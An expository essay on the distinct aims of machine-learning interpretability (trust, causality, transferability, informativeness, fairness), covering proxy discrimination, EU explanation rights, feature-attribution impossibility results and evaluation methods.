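| Trust and causality | A loan officer learns that the model is usually right about salaried applicants and wrong about the self-employed, but not what makes people repay | The partial dependence plot gives the true effect of vaccination on flu, but not which predictions are wrong |
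| Trust and transferability | A mark on the scan tells a doctor when to follow the AI, but not how the AI would do with a third scanner | LIME shows that a newsgroup classifier uses authors' names and so may fail on web pages, but not which newsgroup posts it gets wrong |
| Trust and informativeness | A sign confirms that the diagnosis is right, but the doctor would have ordered a biopsy anyway | Chess players learn an idea from AlphaZero, but not when AlphaZero makes mistakes |
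| Causality and transferability | A ranking finds genes that cause a drug response, but not whether the model will work at another clinic | LIME shows that a classifier will fail on huskies in snow, but not what makes an animal a husky |
| Causality and informativeness | The flu plot gives the true effect of vaccination, but a hospital deciding how many beds to reserve only needs the predictions | Similar past cases help a doctor with a diagnosis, but do not show what caused the disease |
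| Transferability and informativeness | A heatmap shows that an X-ray model recognises the hospital and may fail elsewhere, but does not help a radiologist read the next X-ray | Similar reviews help people spot fake hotel reviews, but not judge how the AI would do on reviews of other things |

All four aims count as different, but only under these narrow definitions. If informativeness covered any useful information, the middle column would be empty in the three rows with that aim. Trust would include transferability if the contract covered the new conditions, as it does in one of Lipton's readings of trust.

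The test can also divide the aims further. An explanation may help predict how well an X-ray model will work in Indiana but not how well it will work in Spain. Each of Lipton's names therefore covers a group of similar aims, and the number of groups is partly a matter of convenience.

Two aims can pass the test and still be related. For example, a person can learn from a heatmap that a model will fail elsewhere without learning any causes, but a model that is robust to every local change must reflect causal knowledge.

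### Four questions about the asthma rule

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia gives a different result for each aim, though the explanation is the same.

A doctor who wants to know when to trust the model can use the rule if she also knows that asthma patients normally go to intensive care. The low estimate is right for asthma patients who go there, and she can expect it to be too low for one who doesn't. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account by one of the researchers, therefore calls such patterns "not necessarily right or wrong". Its example is an insurance company that uses predicted deaths to set its prices and reserves. The company needs to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and a model predicts this better if it includes the asthma pattern.

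A medical researcher who takes the rule to mean that asthma protects people is almost certainly wrong. But the rule can still suggest the good hypothesis that early intensive care saves many patients with pneumonia.

A hospital that plans to use the model for admissions can tell from the rule that the model will fail, but again only if someone there knows about the intensive care.

Whether the rule is informative depends on the decision. It adds nothing for the insurance company, which can use the predictions alone. A doctor who took it at face value when deciding whom to send home would make worse decisions than she would without it.

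Lipton discusses the case under transferability in both versions of his paper. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022), a survey for the insurance industry, uses it to show the value of modularity, meaning that people can interpret parts of a model independently. Both uses are reasonable, because transferability is what the reader wants to know about and modularity is what made the rule visible.

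### Fairness and the problem of proxies

Lipton's fifth aim, fair and ethical decision-making, is a test of whether the other four cover everything. He asks how we can be sure that predictions of reoffending, which courts use when deciding whom to detain, do not discriminate by race. Accuracy and AUC give little assurance of this, so people who demand fairness often demand interpretable models.

Fairness counts as a separate aim under this test. The loan officer's pattern about salaried and self-employed applicants contains nothing about race, and an explanation could show that a model uses race without helping anyone foresee which of its predictions are wrong. Jacovi and colleagues treat fairness as another contract under trust, but it would still need its own evidence.

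Discrimination is hardest to find when a model uses a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a protected attribute such as race. Suppose a bank's model uses only one feature, whether a borrower lives in the north or south of the city. The table shows past loans to two ethnic groups in two invented cities.

| Loans repaid | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| City 1, group A | 255 of 300 (85%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
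| City 1, group B | 85 of 100 (85%) | 225 of 300 (75%) |
| City 2, group A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| City 2, group B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |

In both cities, 85% of borrowers in the north and 75% in the south repaid, so training produces the same model. If the bank lends to people whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%, it accepts everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. If the applicants are like the past borrowers, it accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B.

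In City 1, the address predicts repayment within each group. In City 2, the address helps the bank only because it indicates a person's group. The bank there refuses people from group A who live in the south, though 90% of them would repay, and lends to people from group B who live in the north, though only 70% of them would.

"You live in the south" is a complete and faithful explanation of a refusal in either city. To reveal the proxy in City 2, an auditor must also show that address is associated with group and does not predict repayment once group is known. Both facts come from data about the borrowers, and no explanation of the model contains them. Observational SHAP values would not distinguish the two cities either. They can give credit to a feature the model does not use, so an auditor could add group to the data, but group would get the same credit in both cities because the calculation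 does not use repayment data.

A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnic groups can't make this comparison. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent changes to the EU's AI Act give organisations more scope to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

An auditor with such data can see the gap between 75% and 25% without any explanation, by counting the bank's decisions. The explanation shows how the gap arises. Group B still gets far fewer loans in City 1, so whether the bank may use addresses there remains a legal and ethical question that neither the count nor the explanation can settle.

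A causal definition of discrimination seems to avoid some of this work. Pearl described the central question in an employment case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The bank does not discriminate in either city by this definition, because changing an applicant's group but not their address never changes the decision. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses an objection by Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that this treats race as no more than skin type. Race is a social category that affects much of a person's life, possibly including where they live, so we cannot change it and hold everything else fixed. Some methods instead separate the causal paths from race to a decision and count only some as unfair, but they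 require a causal graph, and someone has to choose which paths are unfair.

### How a convincing explanation can hide discrimination

Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. He compares this to university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that appeals to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. These explanations are convincing because a university could legitimately look for such qualities.

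The misleading explanations in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment worked in the same way. They were unfaithful to the model, so a test of faithfulness could in principle have exposed them.

A faithful explanation can hide discrimination too. Suppose an admissions model uses a leadership score, and the interviewers who award it score women lower than men with the same record. "Your leadership score was too low" then accurately explains the model's decision. The discrimination happened before the model received the score, so an auditor has to examine how the interviewers awarded it.

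People who claim that explanations make decisions fairer often overlook such difficulties. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and grouped the claims into seven types. They concluded that the claims were often vague or simplistic, lacked a stated ethical basis, or did not match what the methods can do. They see explanations as one of many tools for improving fairness. The example of the two cities shows why, since an explanation of the model gives an auditor only one of the facts they need.

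### Contesting a decision

A person refused a loan may care less about whether the bank is fair in general than about getting a wrong decision corrected. Lipton noted that the European rules under discussion in 2016 suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. He concluded that a useful explanation must present clear reasoning based on claims that could be shown to be false, and must offer a way to dispute those claims and have the decision changed if they are false. He found that researchers had paid little attention to this.

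The explanation "We require four credit accounts and you have two" meets the first condition, because the applicant can prove that she has five. "Your overall profile was unfavourable" does not meet it, because she can't disprove it. The second condition depends mostly on the bank, which needs staff who will correct the record and run the model again, whatever explanation method it uses.

Contesting a decision differs from recourse, where the applicant changes her circumstances to get a better result. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show an unpaid debt, and either removing the debt or opening two accounts would get her loan approved. A recourse method that selects the easiest change might recommend opening the accounts and leave out the debt. The applicant could get her loan that way, but she wouldn't discover the error. An explanation that lists every recorded fact might let her find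 a mistake but not show her what to do if the facts are right.

She may also accept the facts but object to the rule, for example because she thinks her address should not matter. To argue this, she would need data like that in the table of two cities, which an explanation of her own refusal does not contain.

### The right to an explanation in European law

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone is not enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that believes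 the information includes trade secrets must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court connected this right to the right to contest an automated decision, which people can't use effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The Court's requirements resemble faithfulness and intelligibility. A company that supplies only the formula can fail them, even if its model is fully transparent. But the ruling does less to reveal proxies. The bank could tell a refused applicant in either city that living in the north would have changed the result. This would be true and easy to understand, but it wouldn't show her whether the bank was using her address as a proxy for her ethnic group.

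Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

It is less clear when this right takes effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

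Applicants may still gain little from it before December 2027, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. Systems that organisations start using before the new date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have separate rules. A bank that keeps its current model could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover the model.

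### Longer lists of aims

Lipton has kept five aims but renamed some of them. *“Interpretable” Machine Learning*, a later set of lecture slides by Lipton and Chai, lists "out-of-domain performance" where the earlier paper had transferability and "insight" where it had informativeness.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications and named nine goals, each with its main audience. Five correspond to Lipton's, and the others are confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. The review cites more than 100 papers for informativeness but only nine for trustworthiness and seven for causality. The difference may reflect what researchers want or how easily a paper can claim to provide information.

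*What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) collects more than two dozen wishes from the literature and links them to five groups: users, developers, people affected by decisions, organisations that deploy systems, and regulators.

These lists mix aims with properties of models and explanations. An aim needs a success condition that an explanation could meet or fail to meet. The table sorts the four goals that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues added and four of the wishes that Langer and colleagues collected.

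| Item | What it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Mainly a property of the model | It generalises robustness and stability, which a model can have without any explanation |
| Accessibility | An aim | The explanation should let non-experts help improve the model |
| Interactivity | A property of the explanation | It describes how people receive and use the explanation |
| Privacy awareness | An aim | The explanation should reveal whether the model has stored private information |
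| Robustness | A property of the model | Tests can measure it without an explanation |
| Acceptance | An aim, often of the organisation that deploys the system | A plausible explanation may achieve it without being faithful |
| Legal compliance | An aim | The law sets the success condition |
| Ease of debugging | An aim | The explanation should help developers find and repair faults |

Accessibility and ease of debugging both concern improving a model, an aim missing from Lipton's list. This aim differs from transferability, since the heatmaps of the X-ray network showed that it might fail elsewhere but not how to repair it. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), names troubleshooting and high-stakes decisions as the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model.

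Privacy is another new aim, though explanations can also threaten it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that outsiders who can explain a model's internal relationships may learn about the people in its training data.

Confusing an aim of interpretability with a property of the model can change what counts as success. Delcaillau and colleagues present Lipton's five aims as "criteria of an interpretable model" and define transferability as a model's ability to adapt to slightly different situations. An opaque network that worked in every hospital would meet this criterion even if nobody understood it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this mistake by stating that not every transferable model is explainable.

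### One aim or one core

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, take the opposite approach and define the field by one aim. For them, interpretable machine learning means using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They judge an interpretation by three standards:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, for particular groups as well as on average.
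- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

They keep causal inference separate, but accept that interpretations can suggest causes for researchers to test.

The definition suits a biologist better than an auditor. An auditor who suspects that an image classifier discriminates by race wants to know what the classifier learned, whether or not that relationship holds in the world. Murdoch and colleagues include such audits, and say that descriptive accuracy can matter more for them. The third standard, relevance, therefore still depends on purpose, since what is relevant varies with the audience and its problem. High scores on the first two standards also do not prevent a false conclusion about the world, as the microphone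 model shows.

Some philosophers argue more broadly that interpretability is one thing and the aims are its uses. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, a neural network's full calculation already explains its output, but it is too long for anyone to grasp. Replacing it with a small linear model is an interpretation, whether a doctor or an auditor asks for it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, similarly defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can gain a meaningful understanding of something, and describes methods as different as SHAP and chains of argument within one framework.

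This view explains why people with different purposes use the same word and often the same methods. It also explains why someone might want to understand a model for no further purpose, a wish that Kim and colleagues take seriously. Langer and colleagues also treat understanding as the step through which an explanation is meant to satisfy people's wishes, so one can accept both a common core and a long list of aims.

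Understanding a model can mean understanding different things about it. In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights helped people understand the small model's calculation but didn't help them understand when it would fail. Lipton notes that people can give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can follow how their brains reach them. Whether people count as interpretable therefore depends on whether one wants to understand their reasons or the workings of their brains.

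Defenders of a common core can reply that each purpose requires a different kind of understanding. Zhong accepts that what counts as meaningful depends on a person's task and background knowledge. Rudin goes further and argues that interpretability differs so much between fields that it can't have an all-purpose definition. She may be wrong that no such definition is possible, since one as general as Zhong's fits every field. But a hospital can't use that definition to decide whether it needs to understand the pneumonia model's arithmetic or the care that asthma patients receive.

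## Whether a method can be judged before its aim is fixed

A developer who has to choose between SHAP and a plain gradient may ask which of them is the better explanation method. If the aims of interpretability are separate, the question may have no answer until the developer adds what the explanation is for. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Judging a method means finding out how well it meets a success condition.
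2. Different aims have different success conditions.
3. Methods rank differently under those conditions.

If all of these are true, methods cannot be ranked until someone names the aim. Lipton concluded from his own version of the argument that researchers should qualify every claim about interpretability. If they call a model transparent, they should say which form of transparency they mean and show that the model has it. For a post-hoc explanation, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

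Judging a method requires a standard, and the test of distinctness in the last section showed that the aims have different standards. Whether methods rank differently under those standards is an empirical question. One explanation method might be the best for every aim, just as one car can be both the fastest and the safest on the market.

### Means and ends

Buchholz (2022) gives the argument a philosophical basis in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the principle of instrumental rationality, that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. An explanation method, which he calls an instrument, is a means. Specifying the end means saying what should be explained (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal).

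A refused loan applicant who knows nothing about machine learning needs the bank's decision explained, and a detailed account of the system's internal processes would be the wrong way to explain it. Another applicant may be curious about machine learning and ask both why the system refused her and how it works inside. She then needs two explanations, so Buchholz thinks knowing the audience is not enough.

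The goal matters even if the topic and the stakeholder stay the same. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000" may help an applicant contest a decision based on wrong data. But it may be bad advice on how to get a loan, because it ignores the causal relationships that determine what happens when she acts on it. Buchholz therefore recommends starting with the goal, then identifying an explanation that would achieve it, and then choosing a method. He complained in 2022 that neither the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the draft AI Act specified the purpose of its transparency requirements. The EU Court of Justice has since identified a purpose for the GDPR's requirements by connecting the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision.

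Buchholz accepts that one method can serve several ends and that several methods can serve the same one. LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifiers, for example, helped people both to foresee poor results on web pages and to improve the classifier. If a method can serve several ends, the best method for one may also be the best for another, so his claim that different ends call for different means doesn't follow from the means-end principle alone. The principle implies that nobody can recommend a method without an end in mind, but whether the recommendation changes with the end depends on what the methods do.

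### What an attribution leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a feature attribution reveals about how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature. Its main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which involve a baseline. A baseline is either a reference input, such as a black image, or a collection of inputs, such as the training data.

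- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output on the baseline: Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where φⱼ is the attribution to feature j and X is drawn from the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

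SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

The difficulty appears even in models with one feature, such as f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x². With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, because both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. But the slope at 1 is +1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so raising the feature to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.88. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

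Models that behave identically near the input can also get very different attributions. Suppose a model outputs x whenever x is at least 0.8, and below that its output falls in a straight line from 6 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8. Near the input x = 1, it is the same as f(x) = x, but its attribution relative to the baseline x = 0 is 1 − 6 = −5. By changing the model around the baseline, we can give the attribution any value without affecting the model's behaviour around the input. The proof of the theorem extends this construction to many features by using models that depend on only one feature, so that completeness and linearity make the attributions of all the others zero.

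The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and attributions do reveal how linear models behave.

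Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near the input, for instance whether its output rises or falls, and decides by some rule that uses only the attributions. Let specificity be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model, taking the worst case over all rising models in the class, and let sensitivity be the same for falling models. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

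Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" scores 1 + 0. Both total 1, so no rule based on attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

A method without guarantees can still work well in practice, since the networks people train may be easier cases than the worst ones in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. One is a calculation for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models. Their conditions don't quite guarantee this. If n is 2 and the baseline is fixed at 0.8, which meets their conditions, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models, because the baseline is so close to the input that the attribution nearly measures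 the slope. The stated range is right if the baseline values also average zero.

The other evidence comes from experiments in which Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. From these they determined whether the feature had to be raised or lowered to increase the output, which matters for recourse, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which is relevant to spurious features. They then checked how well five attribution methods predicted these answers.

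SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, three simpler methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. On images, all five methods were close to guessing. But the image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, while people reading a heatmap usually care about whole regions. The SHAP values for images also came from an approximation that blocks out groups of pixels.

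Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. They state formally that a single size of change works for a whole class of models. This is too strong for a rich class, because a model can be flat at the input and steep right beside it, so how small the change must be depends on the model. They agree that the gradient can fail when the user asks about larger changes.

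Their own recommendation is to ask the model directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. Suppose the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature. According to their formula, n random trials within a distance δ of the input will detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that may vary together, the chance exceeds 90% only after roughly 20,000 trials. But even that many may be affordable for a model that runs quickly, and the user gets an answer to the question that she actually asked.

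### Rankings that change with the question

The theorem doesn't by itself show that rankings reverse, because it considers only questions about local changes. But the ranking does reverse for the one-feature models. The gradient is the better guide to the effect of a small change, while the attribution is better for predicting how far the output would fall if someone set the feature back to 0. The correct answer to that second question is 1 for both models, which equals the attribution. Extending the gradient of f(x) = 3x − 2x² back to 0 would instead predict that the output rises by 1.

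Experiments have produced such reversals too. Chen and colleagues found that interventional SHAP was better for lowering a loan applicant's predicted risk, while observational SHAP was better for finding the genes behind a simulated drug response. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for language models on detecting whether a text contains a given concept and on steering a model so that its output contains the concept. Orgad and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods at steering. The best methods for detection worked on the model's activations, for example by comparing the average activations for texts with and without the concept.

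However, sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either of the *AxBench* tasks. Some comparisons between methods evidently give the same result for different aims, and a developer can reject a method that is worse for all of those aims without choosing among them. But researchers only learned this by testing the methods on both tasks. Instead of the original argument, the evidence supports the more modest conclusion that nobody can assume a ranking for one aim will hold for another.

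### Faithfulness as a common standard

Perhaps every aim requires faithfulness, since an explanation that misdescribes the model seems useless to everyone. Researchers could then compare methods by faithfulness before anyone has said what the explanations are for. For example, if a saliency map barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, a doctor, an auditor or an engineer can't use it to find out what the network has learned.

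But similar past cases, Lipton's example of an informative explanation, can help a doctor without being faithful to the model. Faithfulness is also not enough for learning about causes in the world, as with the microphone model. Faithfulness is a reasonable common standard for the narrower group of aims that depend on how the model works, such as finding which input features it relies on.

Even within that group, faithfulness has to be faithfulness in some respect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment described below, makes this precise by treating an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the original one. Its error is

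L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)]

where D measures the distance between two answers and the average runs over the questions q that someone wants answered. Changing the mix of questions can change which explanation has the smaller error.

For f(x) = 3x − 2x² at the input 1, one could read the attribution of 1 as the line x, which rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. The gradient gives the line 2 − x, which is tangent to the curve at the input.

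| Question | True output | Line from the attribution | Line from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output at 0? | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| What is the output at 1.1? | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The attribution line has the smaller average error if more than one question in eleven is about the output at 0, and the gradient line does if fewer are. Without specifying what people want to know about the model, it is therefore no easier to say which line is more faithful to it than to say which is more interpretable.

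### Findings that have no use yet

Another objection is that researchers who explore a model can't say beforehand how their findings will be used. David Bau argued in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that we do not yet know which techniques will lead to useful insights. Orgad and colleagues accept the point, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

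The argument for separation concerns how methods are judged, so researchers are still free to explore, but exploration alone cannot establish that a method works. A researcher who decides what a method is good for only after seeing the results can usually find some measure on which it does well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends only that researchers report what they chose. Reporting can't prevent this problem, but it lets readers treat the choice as an assumption.

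A finding can still be tested before anyone knows what to do with it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, by Isabelle Lee and colleagues, gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model makes the doctor male. Suppose a neuron causes this choice, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from a profession, or it may respond to men, which would not in itself be a bias. Both readings fit the training data perfectly, but they predict different activations for female doctors and for men in other jobs, so testing the neuron on sentences about these people would distinguish between them.

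This test requires a claim about what should happen on new inputs, but no decision about whether the finding will serve an audit or a repair. The claim determines what counts as success, much as Joshi and colleagues matched claims about a model's parts to the evidence each one needs. A precise claim can therefore replace a named aim when judging an individual finding. "These features are interpretable" would not be precise enough, since no particular activation would contradict it.

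Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate four families of methods by these standards. One family, concept bottleneck models, predicts an outcome through concepts that experts have defined, so an expert who spots a wrong concept can correct it.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
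| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Attention heatmaps | No | No | No |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show how much we can conclude without naming an aim. Attention heatmaps, which display how strongly a model weights each part of its input, fail all three standards, so they come last regardless of how much each standard matters. The order of concept bottleneck models and probes depends on which standard matters more to the person choosing between them.

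### Cheaper tests

Testing a method separately for every purpose is expensive, especially if the participants have to be doctors or lawyers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

| Level | Participants | Example | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
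| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations | The researcher has a concrete application in mind |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people doing a simplified task | People predict a model's output from an explanation | Experts are hard to recruit, or the question is a general one |
| Functionally grounded | None | The researcher measures how few features a model uses | Earlier experiments with people support the measure, the method is still immature, or experiments would be unethical |

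Doshi-Velez and Kim hope that human-grounded tests can measure the quality of an explanation without a specific end-goal. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The argument for separation is a reason to doubt that such tests are neutral. Choosing the better explanation measures plausibility, while predicting the output measures simulatability. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's output did not make better use of its advice. A general test may be easy to run because it measures something other than what the user needs.

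Doshi-Velez and Kim don't intend the cheaper tests to be used on their own. They imagine a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and each cell would record how well the method worked on that task. One cell might show how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers could then use statistics to look for hidden dimensions that make tasks alike and to predict which methods would suit a new task, much as an online shop predicts which products a customer will like.

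The matrix would also directly test the argument for separation. If the methods ranked in the same order in every row, there would be no need to name the aim. But 20 tasks and 20 methods would require 400 experiments, which Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge would be expensive.

The hidden dimensions might also group tasks differently from Lipton's aims. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks may resemble each other in how much time people have, how expert they are, and whether they want to understand a single decision or a general pattern. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both involve a quick decision about one case. If time mattered most, a researcher who had fixed the aim as "trust" would still not know which method to use. This is a reason to describe the purpose in more detail than Lipton's names do.

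However, a test can be easy to run and still be specific to one purpose. The theoretic value that Guo and colleagues define requires a specified decision but no participants.

### Pursuing the end directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan draws a stronger conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to Buchholz, she argues that interpretability is a means to an end, and that talking about it hides the real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination. She thinks people should state these goals and consider every way of achieving them, not just explaining the model. On this view, the notion of interpretability contributes little, and we could do without it.

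Several results support her. The most reliable way to test whether a model responds to a feature was to change the feature. A loan officer can find out where a model is accurate by splitting the test results, and an auditor can measure a gap between ethnic groups by counting decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished once both had formal definitions, without needing interpretability. They also name systems that need no explanation, such as those that sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions, because errors do little harm or long experience has shown that the systems work.

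But people can pursue a goal directly only if they can tell whether they have reached it. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the need for interpretability comes from problems being incompletely formulated, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. The problem of making a self-driving car safe is incompletely formulated, because nobody can list every situation in which the car might fail. In the pneumonia project, the goal of keeping patients safe was clear from the start, but people discovered the danger to asthma patients only because they could read the rule.

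This is the best reply to Krishnan, and it leaves much of her position intact. On this view, explanations help people find goals and tests they have overlooked, while direct tests remain better for goals they can already measure.

Buchholz accepts that explanations serve further goals, but argues in reply that they always do so by changing what somebody believes or understands, so the field is still epistemic. That is true of explanations, but it does not show that anyone needs them, and Krishnan's point was that other ways of reaching those goals may work better. People who value understanding for its own sake, as Kim and colleagues do, can answer more directly that understanding is itself one of the goals.

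Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, agree with Krishnan that claims should concern specific uses, but they want to keep the methods. They compare the methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, and both are useful even though neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. A broad name for a field, such as "medicine", does little harm if the people in it say what each instrument is for.

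### From a broad goal to a target use case

Valerie Chen and colleagues propose a three-step procedure for choosing and evaluating interpretability methods. Researchers and the people who will use a method first narrow a broad goal to a "target use case", a problem specific enough for them to check whether the method solves it. They then make sure that simpler tools aren't enough and select methods that might help. Finally, they evaluate these methods on the target use case.

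Their invented example is a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" could mean many things, so the team asks what is worrying her. She suspects that the model reports a tennis racket because there is a person in the photograph, whether or not there is a racket. This narrows the goal to detecting spurious correlations, and then to those between two objects that usually appear together. The team treats objects that rarely appear together as a separate problem, because there are few photographs from which to learn how the model handles the combination.

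The team chooses two methods to compare. One is a new method that finds the patches of the image that would have to change for the model to stop detecting a racket, and the other is Grad-CAM, an established kind of saliency map. The team displays the patches as a heatmap, which assumes that the patches that must change are also the most important ones. Valerie Chen and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions. They warn against a similar step, treating SHAP values as slopes, which is the mistake that the one-feature models expose.

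The evaluation has three stages:

1. The team checks that each method does what it is designed to do, for example that changing the marked patches really changes the prediction.
2. It trains models on datasets with and without an artificial link between the two objects. Since it knows which models have the fault, it can calculate whether the explanations of the faulty ones point to the person more often.
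3. It gives data scientists the explanations and counts how often they identify the faulty models.

Valerie Chen and colleagues call the first stage a test of faithfulness and the other two tests of usefulness, and they complain that researchers often present evidence of faithfulness as if it were evidence of usefulness. When a cheap measure from the first stage predicts success in the later ones, other researchers can use it with more confidence for the same kind of problem. This sensibly answers the complaint about cost, because the expensive experiment has to be done only once for each kind of problem.

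The procedure works best for faults that someone already suspects. The data scientist had thought of the person in the picture before the team chose a method. A method that passes all three stages may still fail to alert a developer who does not suspect the fault, the situation Adebayo and colleagues simulated with the hospital tag.

### Actions and baselines

Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by its "actionability", the extent to which its findings lead to decisions that serve some purpose outside the field. They criticize researchers for mostly comparing interpretability methods with each other, and call this "grading on a curve". Someone who proposes steering a model's activations to make it refuse harmful requests should compare the result with what a well-written prompt and a small amount of fine-tuning achieve. The intervention should also leave the model's other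 abilities unchanged and work on more than one model.

Orgad and colleagues have other criteria for explanations that people use to decide whether to follow a model. These include whether the explanation improves the decision and whether it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Their criteria therefore depend on the type of action, as we would expect if the argument for separation is right. The criteria seem difficult to meet even for researchers who try. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

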